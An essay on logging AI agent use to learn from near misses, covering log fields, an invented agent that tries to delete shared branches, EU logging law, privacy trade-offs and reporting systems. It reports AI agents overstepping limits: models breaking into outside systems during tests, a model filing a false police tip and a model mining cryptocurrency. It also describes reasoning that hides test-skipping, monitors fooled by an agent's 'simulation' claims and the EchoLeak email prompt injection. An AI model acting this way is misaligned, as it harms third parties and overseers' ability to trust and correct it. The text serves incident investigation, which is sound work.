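| Every use, including uneventful ones | How many chances for error were there? | The error rate | Software |
| Task and instructions | What did the user ask for? | Whether an action was a mistake | Software |
| Model version and settings | Which system did the work? | Whether an update made the tool better or worse | Software |
| Tools and permissions | What was the agent able to do? | How much damage was possible, and which hazards remain | Software |
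| Outputs, actions and results | What did the tool do, and what changed? | Whether an action took effect | Software |
| What the reviewer saw and opened | What could the reviewer have noticed? | Whether the screen hid the error or the reviewer overlooked it | Software |
| Review time | How long did the reviewer look? | Whether there was time to check at all | Software |
| Decision and changes | What did the reviewer accept, reject or correct? | How many errors the review removed | Software |
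| Who noticed the problem, how and when | Which check worked? | Which checks are worth their cost | A person |
| What prevented harm | Was it a safeguard or luck? | Whether the next such error would also be harmless | A person |
| Worst plausible outcome, and whether anyone could undo it | How serious was the near miss? | Which near misses to investigate first | A person |
| Errors found later | What did the reviewer miss? | Whether a clean record reflects a good tool or poor review | A person |
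| Mark on planted errors | Was the error a test? | The catch rate, and the tool's own error rate | Software |

Software can fill in nine of these fields for every use. People write the other four, and only for errors above the office's severity threshold. Small corrections need no extra work because the record of the reviewer's changes already includes them.

### What software can record for every use

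The log should include a short entry for each uneventful use, because the office can't calculate an error rate without these entries. For an agent, the log should also include commands that ran without an approval prompt, or it will cover only the actions that somebody had a chance to stop.

Whether an action was a mistake often depends on the request, so the log should keep the user's exact words. It should also keep the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, which users normally don't see. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), a framework for investigating agents' failures, gives an example from May 2025. After a change to its system prompt, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up a South African political controversy in unrelated conversations, which nobody could have explained from the users' questions alone.

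The log should record the exact model version and settings, because one product name can cover several versions. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model became excessively flattering. A log that gave only the name "GPT-4o" would not distinguish replies from before and after the update. Recording the version and settings also lets someone repeat the task later under the same conditions.

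Errors that look like bad judgement by the model sometimes start in a tool. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer support agent that usually looks up a customer's past orders. When the order system limits the number of requests, the agent can't see the history and gives generic advice. The transcript needs to include the failed request, because without it an investigator would probably blame the model. Ezell and colleagues also recommend recording the tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping basket, before, during and after the agent uses it. This helps show whether an action took effect.

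The log should store both the command the agent issued and what the screen showed the reviewer, since a long command may not fit on the screen. If the dangerous part was out of sight, the office needs a better screen, and more training for reviewers would not help much. To measure review time, the software should record when the prompt appeared and how long its window was in front. For a drafted document, the log should keep both the tool's draft and the final version so that someone can compare them.

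The software should also mark planted errors, out of the reviewer's sight, so that they don't count towards the tool's own error rate.

### What people have to add

Automatic monitoring misses many problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The log must therefore be easy for people to add to, including on behalf of a client who phones with a complaint. Each entry should give the date of the error and the date someone noticed it, so that readers can see how long errors stay hidden.

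The person who writes the entry also records what prevented the harm and which protections had already failed. The worst plausible outcome has to be estimated. Sidhu and colleagues propose that people filing a first report label each answer as known, estimated or unknown, and the same labels would suit a log. An estimate of severity can also help in deciding how much an AI system may do without a person, since Ghanem includes consequence and reversibility among the criteria for that decision. If several near misses with one kind of command could have done permanent damage, that kind of command should probably need approval every time.

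An error that someone finds months later should be recorded with the output it came from, so that the office can count it against the review that missed it. The software should add the new information with its own date and leave the original entry unchanged. If people could rewrite old entries, nobody could tell what the office had known at the time.

### A complete record of one near miss

In this invented example, a developer asks an agent to tidy up old branches, meaning the ones on her own computer. The agent instead selects branches on the shared server, where her colleagues keep work that is not yet part of the main code.

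| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Approval prompt number 1,261 for the team in November. 12 November 2026, 16:42:25. |
| Task and instructions | The developer wrote: "Tidy up the old branches." The system prompt contained nothing about branches. |
| Model version and settings | Agent software 4.2, model version of 2 November. Manual approval was on. |
| Tools and permissions | Command line, with the developer's own login. The login allows her to delete any branch on the shared server. The task needed access only to her computer. |
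| Outputs, actions and results | The agent listed all branches, selected 14 on the shared server that had not changed for 90 days, and issued one command to delete them. It did not check whether their contents were in the main code. The server refused the command because the login had expired. Branches on the server before: 61. After: 61. |
| What the reviewer saw and opened | The description "Remove stale branches" and a command that showed 3 of the 14 names. She did not open the full list. |
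| Review time | 6 seconds, with the window in front. |
| Decision and changes | She approved the command unchanged at 16:42:31. She refused a second attempt at 16:44:10 and commented "local branches only". |
| Who noticed, how and when | The developer, at 16:43:55. When the agent asked her to log in again, she opened the full list and recognised a colleague's branch. |
| What prevented harm | Luck: her login had expired at 16:00. Her own review had failed, and the server had no rule against deleting other people's branches. |
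| Worst plausible outcome | Estimated: the loss of six days' work on two branches that existed nowhere else. An administrator can restore a deleted branch for 14 days, but the owner was on leave until 30 November and might not have noticed in time. |
| Errors found later | 19 November: a colleague searched for similar commands and found that the agent had deleted two shared branches on 3 October, with approval. Their contents were already in the main code, so nobody lost work. The team opened a separate entry. |
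| Planted error | No. |

A transcript alone would show an approved command and an expired login, which looks like a routine technical fault. A count of commands that software blocked as dangerous would omit this event, because the server refused the command for an unrelated reason. Only the entries people wrote show that the team nearly lost six days' work.

Several fixes also follow from the record. The approval screen could show the number of branches and that they are on the shared server. The agent could use a login that can't delete other people's branches, and the server could let only a branch's owner delete it. A manager who knew only that the developer had approved the command in six seconds might have told her to be more careful, which would have left those weaknesses in place.

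### Finding out why the agent did it

Ezell and colleagues designed their framework to link possible causes to the information an investigator needs to test them. It sorts those causes into three kinds. The researchers use "incident" for events that cause harm, but say the framework also works for hazards, and it suits near misses equally well. In the framework, "scaffolding" means the code that passes instructions and results between the model, its tools and the user.

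| Kind of cause | What it covers | In the branch example | Information that helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, system prompt, scaffolding | The approval screen cut the list off after three names | System prompt, logs of the scaffolding, technical documentation, records of changes |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, and the information available to the agent | The request was vague, and the login gave more access than the task needed | The user's instructions, web pages and other outside material, details of each tool |
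| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The agent treated a branch's age as proof that nobody needed it | Written reasoning, outputs and actions, times and other identifying data |

The three kinds often occur together, and different people can fix each one. The agent's maker can change the screen, the employer can restrict the login, and the developer can write a clearer request. Ezell and colleagues stress that "cognitive" is a label for observable failures and doesn't imply that an agent thinks like a person.

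Without the right records, an investigator may be unable to tell what caused an incident. Ezell and colleagues examine EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft fixed in 2025 after researchers reported it. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data. Public information shows that Copilot's filters failed, but not whether the model mistook the instructions for a genuine request or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Ezell and colleagues conclude that investigators would need activity logs, the model's written reasoning and records of changes to Copilot's defences to find the cause and judge whether the fix was adequate.

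An investigator can also repeat the task if the log contains the instructions and settings and the same model version is still available. Suppose the team copies its code and gives the agent the same request 20 times, and the agent selects shared branches in 6 of those runs. The estimated error rate for this request is then 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 54%. That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show that the error isn't rare for this request, which a single near miss can't establish.

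The framework's main gap is information about the reviewer. Ezell and colleagues draw on methods for analysing human error, including one from aviation that has a separate category for unsafe supervision. Yet their list of the information an investigator needs has no entry for a person who supervises the agent. It includes the output the software returned to the user, but not what the person opened, how long they looked or why they agreed. An investigator with everything on the list could learn why the agent chose the shared branches without learning why the developer approved.

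The framework's four kinds of cognitive error could also explain her mistake. She may not have noticed that the list was incomplete, or not have understood that the command applied to the shared server. She may have understood it and decided that old branches didn't matter, or meant to refuse and clicked the wrong button. The review fields help to separate these explanations. She had not opened the list, which makes the first likely, and her later comment suggests that she never meant to delete shared branches. Someone would have to ask her to narrow the explanations further.

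Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which can help investigators understand what an agent was trying to do. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI evaluation in which an agent's written reasoning contained a plan to cheat by skipping tests of its code. But they also cite research from 2023 which found that such reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer. Training can make this problem worse, because a model can learn to hide its cheating when developers penalise it for writing about it.

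The log should therefore record the agent's written reasoning as one more output, and an investigator should check it against the agent's actions. Suppose the agent had written that all 14 branches were already part of the main code. The list of commands shows that it never checked, so the statement would have had no basis, whatever led the agent to write it. Reasoning that mentions no bad intention is weak evidence that nothing was wrong. An explanation requested from the agent afterwards is no better, because the model produces it the same way as any other text.

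### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known legal duties to keep logs of AI use. They apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk:

- Article 12 requires that such a system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The records must help people to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor it after its release.
- Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
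- Article 26(6) places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

Both retention duties give way to other laws, especially on data protection, where those set a different period.

None of these duties apply yet. Those for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU passed an amending law that postponed them to 2 December 2027. That law took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields concerned. The duties for high-risk AI inside products that already have EU safety rules start on 2 August 2028. A separate grace period covers some systems that are on the market before the duties begin. A coding agent or a law firm's drafting tool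 would not usually count as high-risk, so most offices that use them will have to decide for themselves what to log.

The Act leaves most of the detail to technical standards, and two are in preparation. ISO and IEC put a draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, to a vote between November 2025 and February 2026. Its European companion, prEN 18229-1, links logging to the Act's requirements. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final draft and that the European standard was out for comment. The planned publication dates in Europe are 14 June and 30 May 2027. Once the EU has cited such a standard in its Official Journal, the law presumes that a system that follows it meets the corresponding requirements.

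The international draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), allows for nearly every field in the table. An entry can include the time, the source, the type of event, its content and its severity, and people can add notes by hand. But under the draft, organisations are to select which events to log by risk. Users' requests and their outcomes are among the possible triggers for an entry, so a log could include uneventful use, but an organisation could also decide that such use poses no risk and leave it out. According to the draft, developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running, which is a good reason to record the basic facts of every use from the start.

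The draft standards and Article 12 cover reviewers only briefly. The ISO/IEC draft gives a user's override of the system as an example of an event, but an office also needs to record approvals, because that is where missed errors occur. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the European draft, defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning. Article 12 requires logs to identify the people who check results only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and even then the log need not show what they looked at or for how long. CEN's definition of an event includes an expected change that fails to occur, so an organisation could choose to log that a reviewer never opened the evidence.

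The purposes differ too. CEN defines harm as injury to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights, and damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of these. The loss of six days' programming would normally fall outside that definition. But the draft is likely to be stricter than many offices about how long to keep logs. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the organisation has to keep the log until people can identify the harm and establish its cause.

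### The case against recording everything

A log with all thirteen fields would contain a lot of private information. A law firm's transcripts might include a client's medical history, and a developer's might include customer records. Sidhu and colleagues accept that full traceability may require data that increases privacy risks, and that collecting less can leave too little detail to reconstruct what happened.

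The usual way to protect privacy in a log is redaction, in which software removes names, account numbers and similar details. Ezell and colleagues suggest redacted logs for incident reports, with fuller ones available to investigators on request. Redaction protects people less than it seems to. Sidhu and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive details from data that an organisation has pseudonymised or combined into totals. Redaction can also hide the error. If a tool gets one digit of an account number wrong and the software blanks out all account numbers, the entry no longer shows the mistake. Replacing each number with its own code would at least show that the tool's number differed from the correct one.

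Passwords are an easier case, since an investigator rarely needs to read one. Software can remove access tokens in a standard format, but it could easily miss a password typed mid-sentence. Offices can limit the damage with encryption, logins that expire within hours and a short list of people who may open transcripts, though those people, and anyone who steals their logins, can still read everything.

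Staff may object most strongly to the review fields, which amount to surveillance even if the employer collects them for safety. The best protection is a rule that nobody may use these fields to appraise individuals. The employer can support this rule by storing names separately, reporting results only for whole teams and logging every time someone looks up a name. Employers in Europe have a further reason for restraint, because the AI Act treats software that monitors or evaluates employees' performance as high-risk.

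Such a rule has limits. In a team of three, everyone will know whose reviews took six seconds. Staff also know that an employer can change the rule after a serious mistake, when the temptation to blame someone is greatest. An office that can't credibly promise to keep the rule would do better to drop the timing field, which is weak evidence, and measure what share of planted errors the whole team catches.

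Storing the log costs less than reading it. Suppose 50 developers each run 10 sessions a day, 250 days a year. At 2 megabytes each, their 125,000 transcripts would take up 250 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Spending ten minutes reading each transcript would take nearly 21,000 hours a year, the full working time of about twelve people. But software can calculate rates from the short entries, so people need to read only the near misses and a random sample. A 1% sample would take about 208 hours a year. ISO/IEC also warns that logging can slow a system down, which matters more for a busy online service than for an office that drafts letters.

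Keeping logs for a short time reduces both privacy risk and storage costs. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a set initial period and extending it if an investigation is needed. They would also keep logs longer where failures are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent can make purchases. Anthropic's policy for business customers, as they described it in 2025, was similar. The company stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, but for up to two years after it detected a violation of its usage policies.

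An extension helps only if someone notices the problem before the first period ends. In the branch example, a 30-day limit would have deleted the 3 October transcript on 2 November, ten days before anyone had a reason to look for it. An office can choose a better limit by checking how long it took to find past errors. Suppose it finds half of these errors within 30 days, and half of the remainder in each 30 days after that. A 30-day limit then loses the transcripts for 50% of them, a 90-day limit for about 13% and a 180-day limit for less than 2%.

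The office could keep the short entries for several years, full transcripts for about six months, and a small random sample of transcripts for longer, so that it can still look for errors nobody suspected. The short entries are less sensitive than transcripts, but they still show who approved what and when.

The hardest objection to answer is that a log of near misses could be used against the company in a lawsuit. It is evidence that the company knew its tool made mistakes, and in many countries the other side can demand to see it. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from documenting incidents fully. Routinely deleting records offers limited protection, because American courts expect a company to preserve relevant records once it can foresee a lawsuit. But a company without a log will find it hard to prove that its reviewers did their checks.

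The estimate of the worst plausible outcome is the entry an opposing lawyer would most like to quote. Labelling it as an estimate and keeping it separate from the facts may help a court read it fairly, but won't keep it out of court. Some companies will leave the field blank on legal advice. They can still work out the severity of a near miss from the other fields, but they will have to do so again each time they decide which events to investigate first.

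## How logs lead to lessons, and where they fail

An office can fill in all thirteen fields for every use and still learn nothing from them. The advice to "log everything and you will learn" works only if five conditions hold:

1. The log captures the event.
2. The office keeps the record intact until someone needs it.
3. Someone looks at it.
4. The reader, whether a person or a program, recognises the problem.
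5. The office changes something and checks that the change worked.

If each condition holds for nine events in ten, independently of the others, only 59% of events lead to a fix that works. If people look at just 4% of the records, the share drops below 3%, however good the log is. Detailed records of several incidents at AI developers in 2025 and 2026 show which conditions tend to fail.

### What a single record can't show

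The main case comes from Anthropic's tests of its models' hacking skills, which asked the models to find hidden data in a simulated network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three harm events in which a model reached the real internet and gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. In the most serious, the model obtained login credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data.

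The transcripts recorded the models' actions in detail, but they also contained a false statement from Anthropic telling the models that they had no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments, had left the models with access, and neither company knew. A log that copies an agent's permissions from the test plan will repeat this kind of mistake, so it should instead record what a check shows the agent can reach.

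An agent's transcript also can't show everything that happens on other people's systems. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Establishing that this was a near miss took both Anthropic's records, which could show that an AI had sent the tip, and the website's records, which showed that nobody had acted on it.

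### Keeping records until someone needs them

Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). If either Anthropic or the police had deleted their records after 30 days, nobody could have matched the two sets.

In August 2026 Anthropic discovered a fourth case of unauthorised access, which had gone unnoticed for even longer, since January. A company that kept its logs for only six months, the minimum that European law will set for high-risk systems, could have deleted the transcript by then.

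Keeping a record intact also means preventing anyone, including the agent, from altering it. Anthropic reports that its models never tried to conceal evidence in the four incidents, but *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on an agentic Alibaba model called ROME, lists manipulating logs among the deceptive behaviours that developers should rule out. Storing the log where the agent can't write to it takes little effort and guards against this.

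### Why nobody looked

In Anthropic's case, the third condition failed first. The transcripts existed, but nobody searched them for this problem until another company disclosed its own.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | First of the four incidents |
| April | Earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic found in July |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
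| 23 July | Anthropic starts to review its transcripts and stops its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |

Once Anthropic looked, it took about a day to find incidents that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. Part of the delay, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), arose because the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the activity either, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* also reported.

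The delay probably made the later incidents more likely. All four incidents happened in environments from the same partner, where a misconfiguration had left internet access open. If someone had read the January transcript in February and checked the partner's other environments, they might have prevented the later incidents.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that a company has a legal duty to report an incident only once it knows about it, and that finding incidents is expensive. A company that doesn't look therefore saves money and has nothing to report. This is a strong reason to run searches on a fixed schedule, so that nobody has to decide each time whether to look.

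How often to search the logs depends on how quickly harm can follow. In Anthropic's four incidents, each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. A daily search would have had about a 42% chance of starting during a 10-hour run. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted five days, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so a weekly search would have had about a 71% chance of starting before it ended. Scheduled searches therefore help people learn of a problem sooner, but they are unreliable for stopping one. That takes a monitor that works while the agent is running. Anthropic has since added one that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

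### What a sample would have found

Reading a random sample of transcripts is the usual way to save time, but it works badly for rare events. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 test runs, and the three incidents involved six of them. Four of those runs affected the same organisation, and the other two incidents involved one run each. If someone had read n runs chosen at random, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been

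1 − (1 − n/141,006)^6.

For 1,000 runs, this is about 4%. Finding all three incidents is even harder, because the sample must include both single runs and at least one of the other four.

| Runs read | Chance of finding at least one bad run | Chance of finding all three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | About 1 in 700,000 |
| 15,400 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 55,400 | 95% | 13% |

A sample of 1,000 runs would most likely have contained no bad ones, which could have been falsely reassuring. By the rule of three, a clean sample of that size puts the upper limit on the share of bad runs at about 0.3%, which still allows for more than 400 bad runs in 141,006.

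Sampling works much better when the problem is common. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately allowed Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access during a cybersecurity test. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Someone who read ten of the 43 runs at random would have had a 93% chance of finding at least one of the nine.

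For rare and serious events, searching the whole log for a specific sign of trouble works better. If an agent is supposed to have no internet access, any transcript in which it contacts an outside address is worth reviewing. The search still has to cover the right transcripts. In July, Anthropic used an AI agent to save time when searching the runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, but missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had access. It noticed the missing transcripts, one of which contained the January incident, in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

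Comparing run counts can catch some omissions of this kind. If the testing system started 150,000 runs and the search covered 141,000, someone should be able to account for the other 9,000. The comparison would not help if people left those runs out on purpose because they wrongly believed them safe. Part of each random sample should therefore come from records that the targeted search excludes.

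### Recognising the problem

People can look at the right record and still misread it. The firewall protecting the servers used to train ROME reported a burst of violations, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. According to *Let It Flow*, ROME's developers first treated this as an ordinary security problem, such as a faulty network setting or an outside attacker. The violations kept recurring at irregular intervals over several training runs.

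The team found the explanation by matching timestamps in the firewall's records with those in its own system and training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The training logs for those episodes showed the agent starting the actions that led to the traffic, although no task had called for them. The firewall's records did not show who was responsible, and someone reading only the training logs would have had little reason to pick out those episodes.

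The comparison depends on accurate clocks. Suppose an agent runs code for a tenth of the day, in ten-minute bursts. If five alerts have nothing to do with the agent, the chance that all five fall within those bursts is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000, so a complete match is strong evidence of a connection. But if one system's clock is fifteen minutes slow, alerts that the agent caused will appear to fall outside its bursts. Systems should therefore take their time from the same source and record the time zone. Where hundreds of agents run at once, every alert will coincide with some agent's work, so the records also need to identify the machine and the session.

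Anthropic's reading of its transcripts changed between July and September. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment (a model failing to act as its developers intend). It gave weight to the models' written reasoning, which often described the real systems as part of a simulation. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript after changing the evidence it saw. The model still went ahead when they gave it clearer evidence that the systems were real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous.

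The reruns also undermined the most reassuring part of the July account. An unreleased research model had stopped its attack after concluding that its target was real, and Anthropic had cautiously taken this as a sign that newer models behave better. When the researchers restarted that model from the same point, it backed off in only about 5.5% of reruns. The original outcome was mostly luck, and people had read it as a success when "near failure" would have been more accurate. Anthropic could discover this only because it had kept the full transcript and the model.

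Human readers can also reject a correct warning. Anthropic uses automated monitors to flag faulty training tasks, such as those a model can pass by cheating, and people decide what to do about each one. Anthropic reports that these reviewers sometimes dismissed a correct flag as a false alarm, so the faulty task stayed in use for longer than it should have. The company had been creating tasks faster than its systems could vet them, so lack of time may explain these mistakes just as well as habituation. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Offices could also require a written reason for each dismissal and have a second person recheck a few.

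### Can AI read all the logs?

One answer to these problems is that AI can now read the logs, so people don't have to. The best evidence for this is Anthropic's second search. After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for Claude to review. If people spent ten minutes on each of those, the review would take nearly 900 of them working full time for a year.

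The Next Web doubts that many other developers could search on this scale, but few offices would need to. The 50-developer team in the earlier example produces 125,000 transcripts a year, fewer than Anthropic searched in July. Cost is no longer a good reason for an office of that size to leave its log unread.

It is harder to know what the AI reader missed. Anthropic reports that the second search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is encouraging, but a reader that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The known incidents may also be easier to find than any unknown ones, since earlier searches had found them.

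Anthropic also tested whether one of its existing monitors, an AI model that reads transcripts afterward, would have caught the first three incidents. The result depended on whether the monitor was given the agent's written reasoning.

| Model in the incident | Monitor sees the agent's reasoning | Monitor sees only instructions, actions and results |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Flags about 1% of actions and probably misses the incident | Flags about 50% of actions |
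| Unreleased research model | Catches the incident | Flags nothing |
| Opus 4.7 | Flags about 50% of actions | No result published |

The monitor accepted Mythos 5's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated. The research model's statements were useful, however, because it eventually wrote about the harm it had done, which Anthropic suggests may have been hard to see from the actions and results alone. A monitor that read the agent's explanations and one that didn't would each have missed one incident, but running both would have caught all three. An office that uses AI to read its logs should therefore have it read important transcripts twice, once with the agent's explanations and once without.

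What an AI reader catches also depends on its instructions. Anthropic tried the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode on the same three incidents. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic attributes the low figure to the research model's run looking unusually like a normal hacking exercise, which the classifier's instructions allow. Newer monitors reliably catch all of this behaviour, but this result is weaker than it sounds because Anthropic built them after the incidents and already knew what they had to find.

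A search for severe cases can also leave milder ones unreported. Anthropic reported that it had found no other incidents as serious. A month later, in October, it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers four kinds of less serious behaviour, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website or working around a restriction to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The two reports are consistent, but someone who read only the first could have concluded that little was left to find.

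Even a very accurate AI reader leaves work for people. If it wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts, people would have to sort through 9,200 false alarms, which would take more than 1,500 hours at ten minutes each.

AI can now do most of the transcript review, but that doesn't show that it recognises incidents when it reads them. Offices can test this as they would with human reviewers, by planting records of known kinds of incident among ordinary transcripts. Some of the planted records should include an innocent-sounding explanation from the agent, since that is what misled the monitor in the Mythos 5 case. Until an office has measured how many planted incidents the AI catches, an AI report that finds no incidents is no better evidence than a human reviewer's run of approvals.

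### Fixing the cause and checking the fix

A recognised problem can go unfixed if nobody has to act on it. Anthropic and Irregular shared responsibility for the environments in Anthropic's tests, and Anthropic concedes that both could have reviewed the transcripts or network records more thoroughly. It decided to handle the fixes as if it were solely responsible, which is sensible after a shared failure. But it is better to put one person in charge of each log beforehand, with the authority to stop the work. That person would run the searches and decide what happens to each finding. The evidence for this is indirect, because none of these cases compares teams with and without such an owner. But misunderstandings like the one between Anthropic and Irregular are easier to prevent when one person has to confirm that the environment is sealed.

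Some fixes are quick and obvious. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic paused its own tests. It now requires partners that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to monitor each run and tell the model explicitly what is off limits.

When a problem is rare, waiting to see whether it comes back takes far too long to test a fix. In July's data, about one run in 23,500 went wrong. At that rate, even if a fix had no effect, the next 1,000 runs would have about a 96% chance of being free of incidents. By the rule of three, it would take around 70,500 runs without an incident to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen.

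A direct test is much faster. If the cause was an open internet connection, someone can check whether an attempt to connect from inside the environment fails. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify that the environment is isolated before every test. A company can also replay old incidents to see whether a new monitor catches them, as Anthropic did. The replay should include some incidents that the monitor's developers have not seen.

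Changes to a model's behaviour are harder to check because no single test is conclusive. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercises in which the only solution was off limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, two newer models. This is a clear improvement, but the problem is far from solved. The figures are weak evidence about ordinary use because the testing software was designed to provoke bad behaviour. In addition, the newer models did serious harm only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

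A test can also be too imprecise to detect the problem it is meant to catch. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with tasks that taught it to accept limits and another without those tasks. The version without them did slightly worse on tests of its behaviour, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much easier to use. It now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually poor behaviour. Before relying on a test like this, a company should work out how large a decline the test could miss and whether a decline of that size would be acceptable.

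## Why people report near misses or stay silent

The incidents at Anthropic and Alibaba left traces in someone's records, but many near misses leave none. Suppose an analyst asks an AI tool for a company's 2024 revenue, sees that the answer is wrong, and types the correct figure into her spreadsheet. The log shows a question and an answer, just as it would if the answer had been right, so the office will learn of the error only if she reports it.

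Comparing the tool's draft with the final version reveals some of these corrections, but only if the user edits the draft in software that keeps a log. Even then, the comparison shows only that a figure changed, not why. The tool may have got it wrong, or the client may have sent a newer one.

The analyst has several reasons to stay silent. Correcting the figure solved her own problem, reporting takes time, and she may expect nobody to act on the report. If she was not supposed to use AI for this work, reporting would also get her into trouble. Pilots have similar reasons to keep quiet about their mistakes, and American aviation has had a system for getting them to report anyway since the 1970s.

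### How pilots report to NASA

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the pilot Gabriel Accascina describes sending one. Another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's instruction to stay out of a busy area of controlled airspace. Accascina took the instruction as permission to enter and briefly clipped the corner. The mistake caused no harm, but it could have been dangerous in heavier traffic.

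A report goes through four steps:

1. The pilot sends a written account to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, and not to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).
2. NASA's analysts read it and can contact the pilot with questions.
3. NASA removes names and other identifying details. It date-stamps the part of the form that bears the pilot's name and sends it back as proof of the report.
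4. NASA adds the account to a public database and publishes lessons in a bulletin called CALLBACK.

The FAA also will not fine pilots or suspend their licences if they inadvertently break a rule and report it to NASA within ten days, although it can still find that they broke the rule. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

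TinyFish's newsletter article *flight recorders without immunity* puts the total at more than a million reports, with no reporter's identity exposed. This is strong evidence that people will report their own mistakes under the conditions pilots get, but it doesn't show which condition matters most, because pilots get all of them together.

The reports can't show how often anything happens. If the database holds 300 reports of runway mix-ups at one airport and 100 at another, the first may have three times as many mix-ups, or its pilots may be three times as likely to report them. Dividing by the number of flights doesn't help, because nobody knows how many mix-ups went unreported. The protection probably also skews which events get reported, because it gives pilots a personal reason to file when they have broken a rule but not when they notice a badly labelled switch. The database is therefore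 useful for learning how things go wrong, but a count from it is only a minimum.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies and other organisations, proposed a similar system for AI agents, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites ASRS as an example to learn from. SAFE would collect reports in confidence, notify affected organisations, look for failures that recur across companies and recommend ways to prevent them. Hugging Face, the victim of July's break-in, helped draft the proposal with Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Red Hat.

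According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would report an incident if an AI system did any of the following:

- accessed or exploited another organisation's system without authorisation
- breached confidential information
- kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that this was unauthorised.

Members would also report certain near misses. Depending on the final wording of that duty, a company could decide that its own blocked attacks don't count. SAFE deals with security, so it wouldn't cover an invented citation in a legal draft.

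The timetable combines details from Axios and Cybersecurity Dive.

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies the affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers if there is credible evidence that the incident exposed their data |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
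| 90 days | Provides an update on the repairs |

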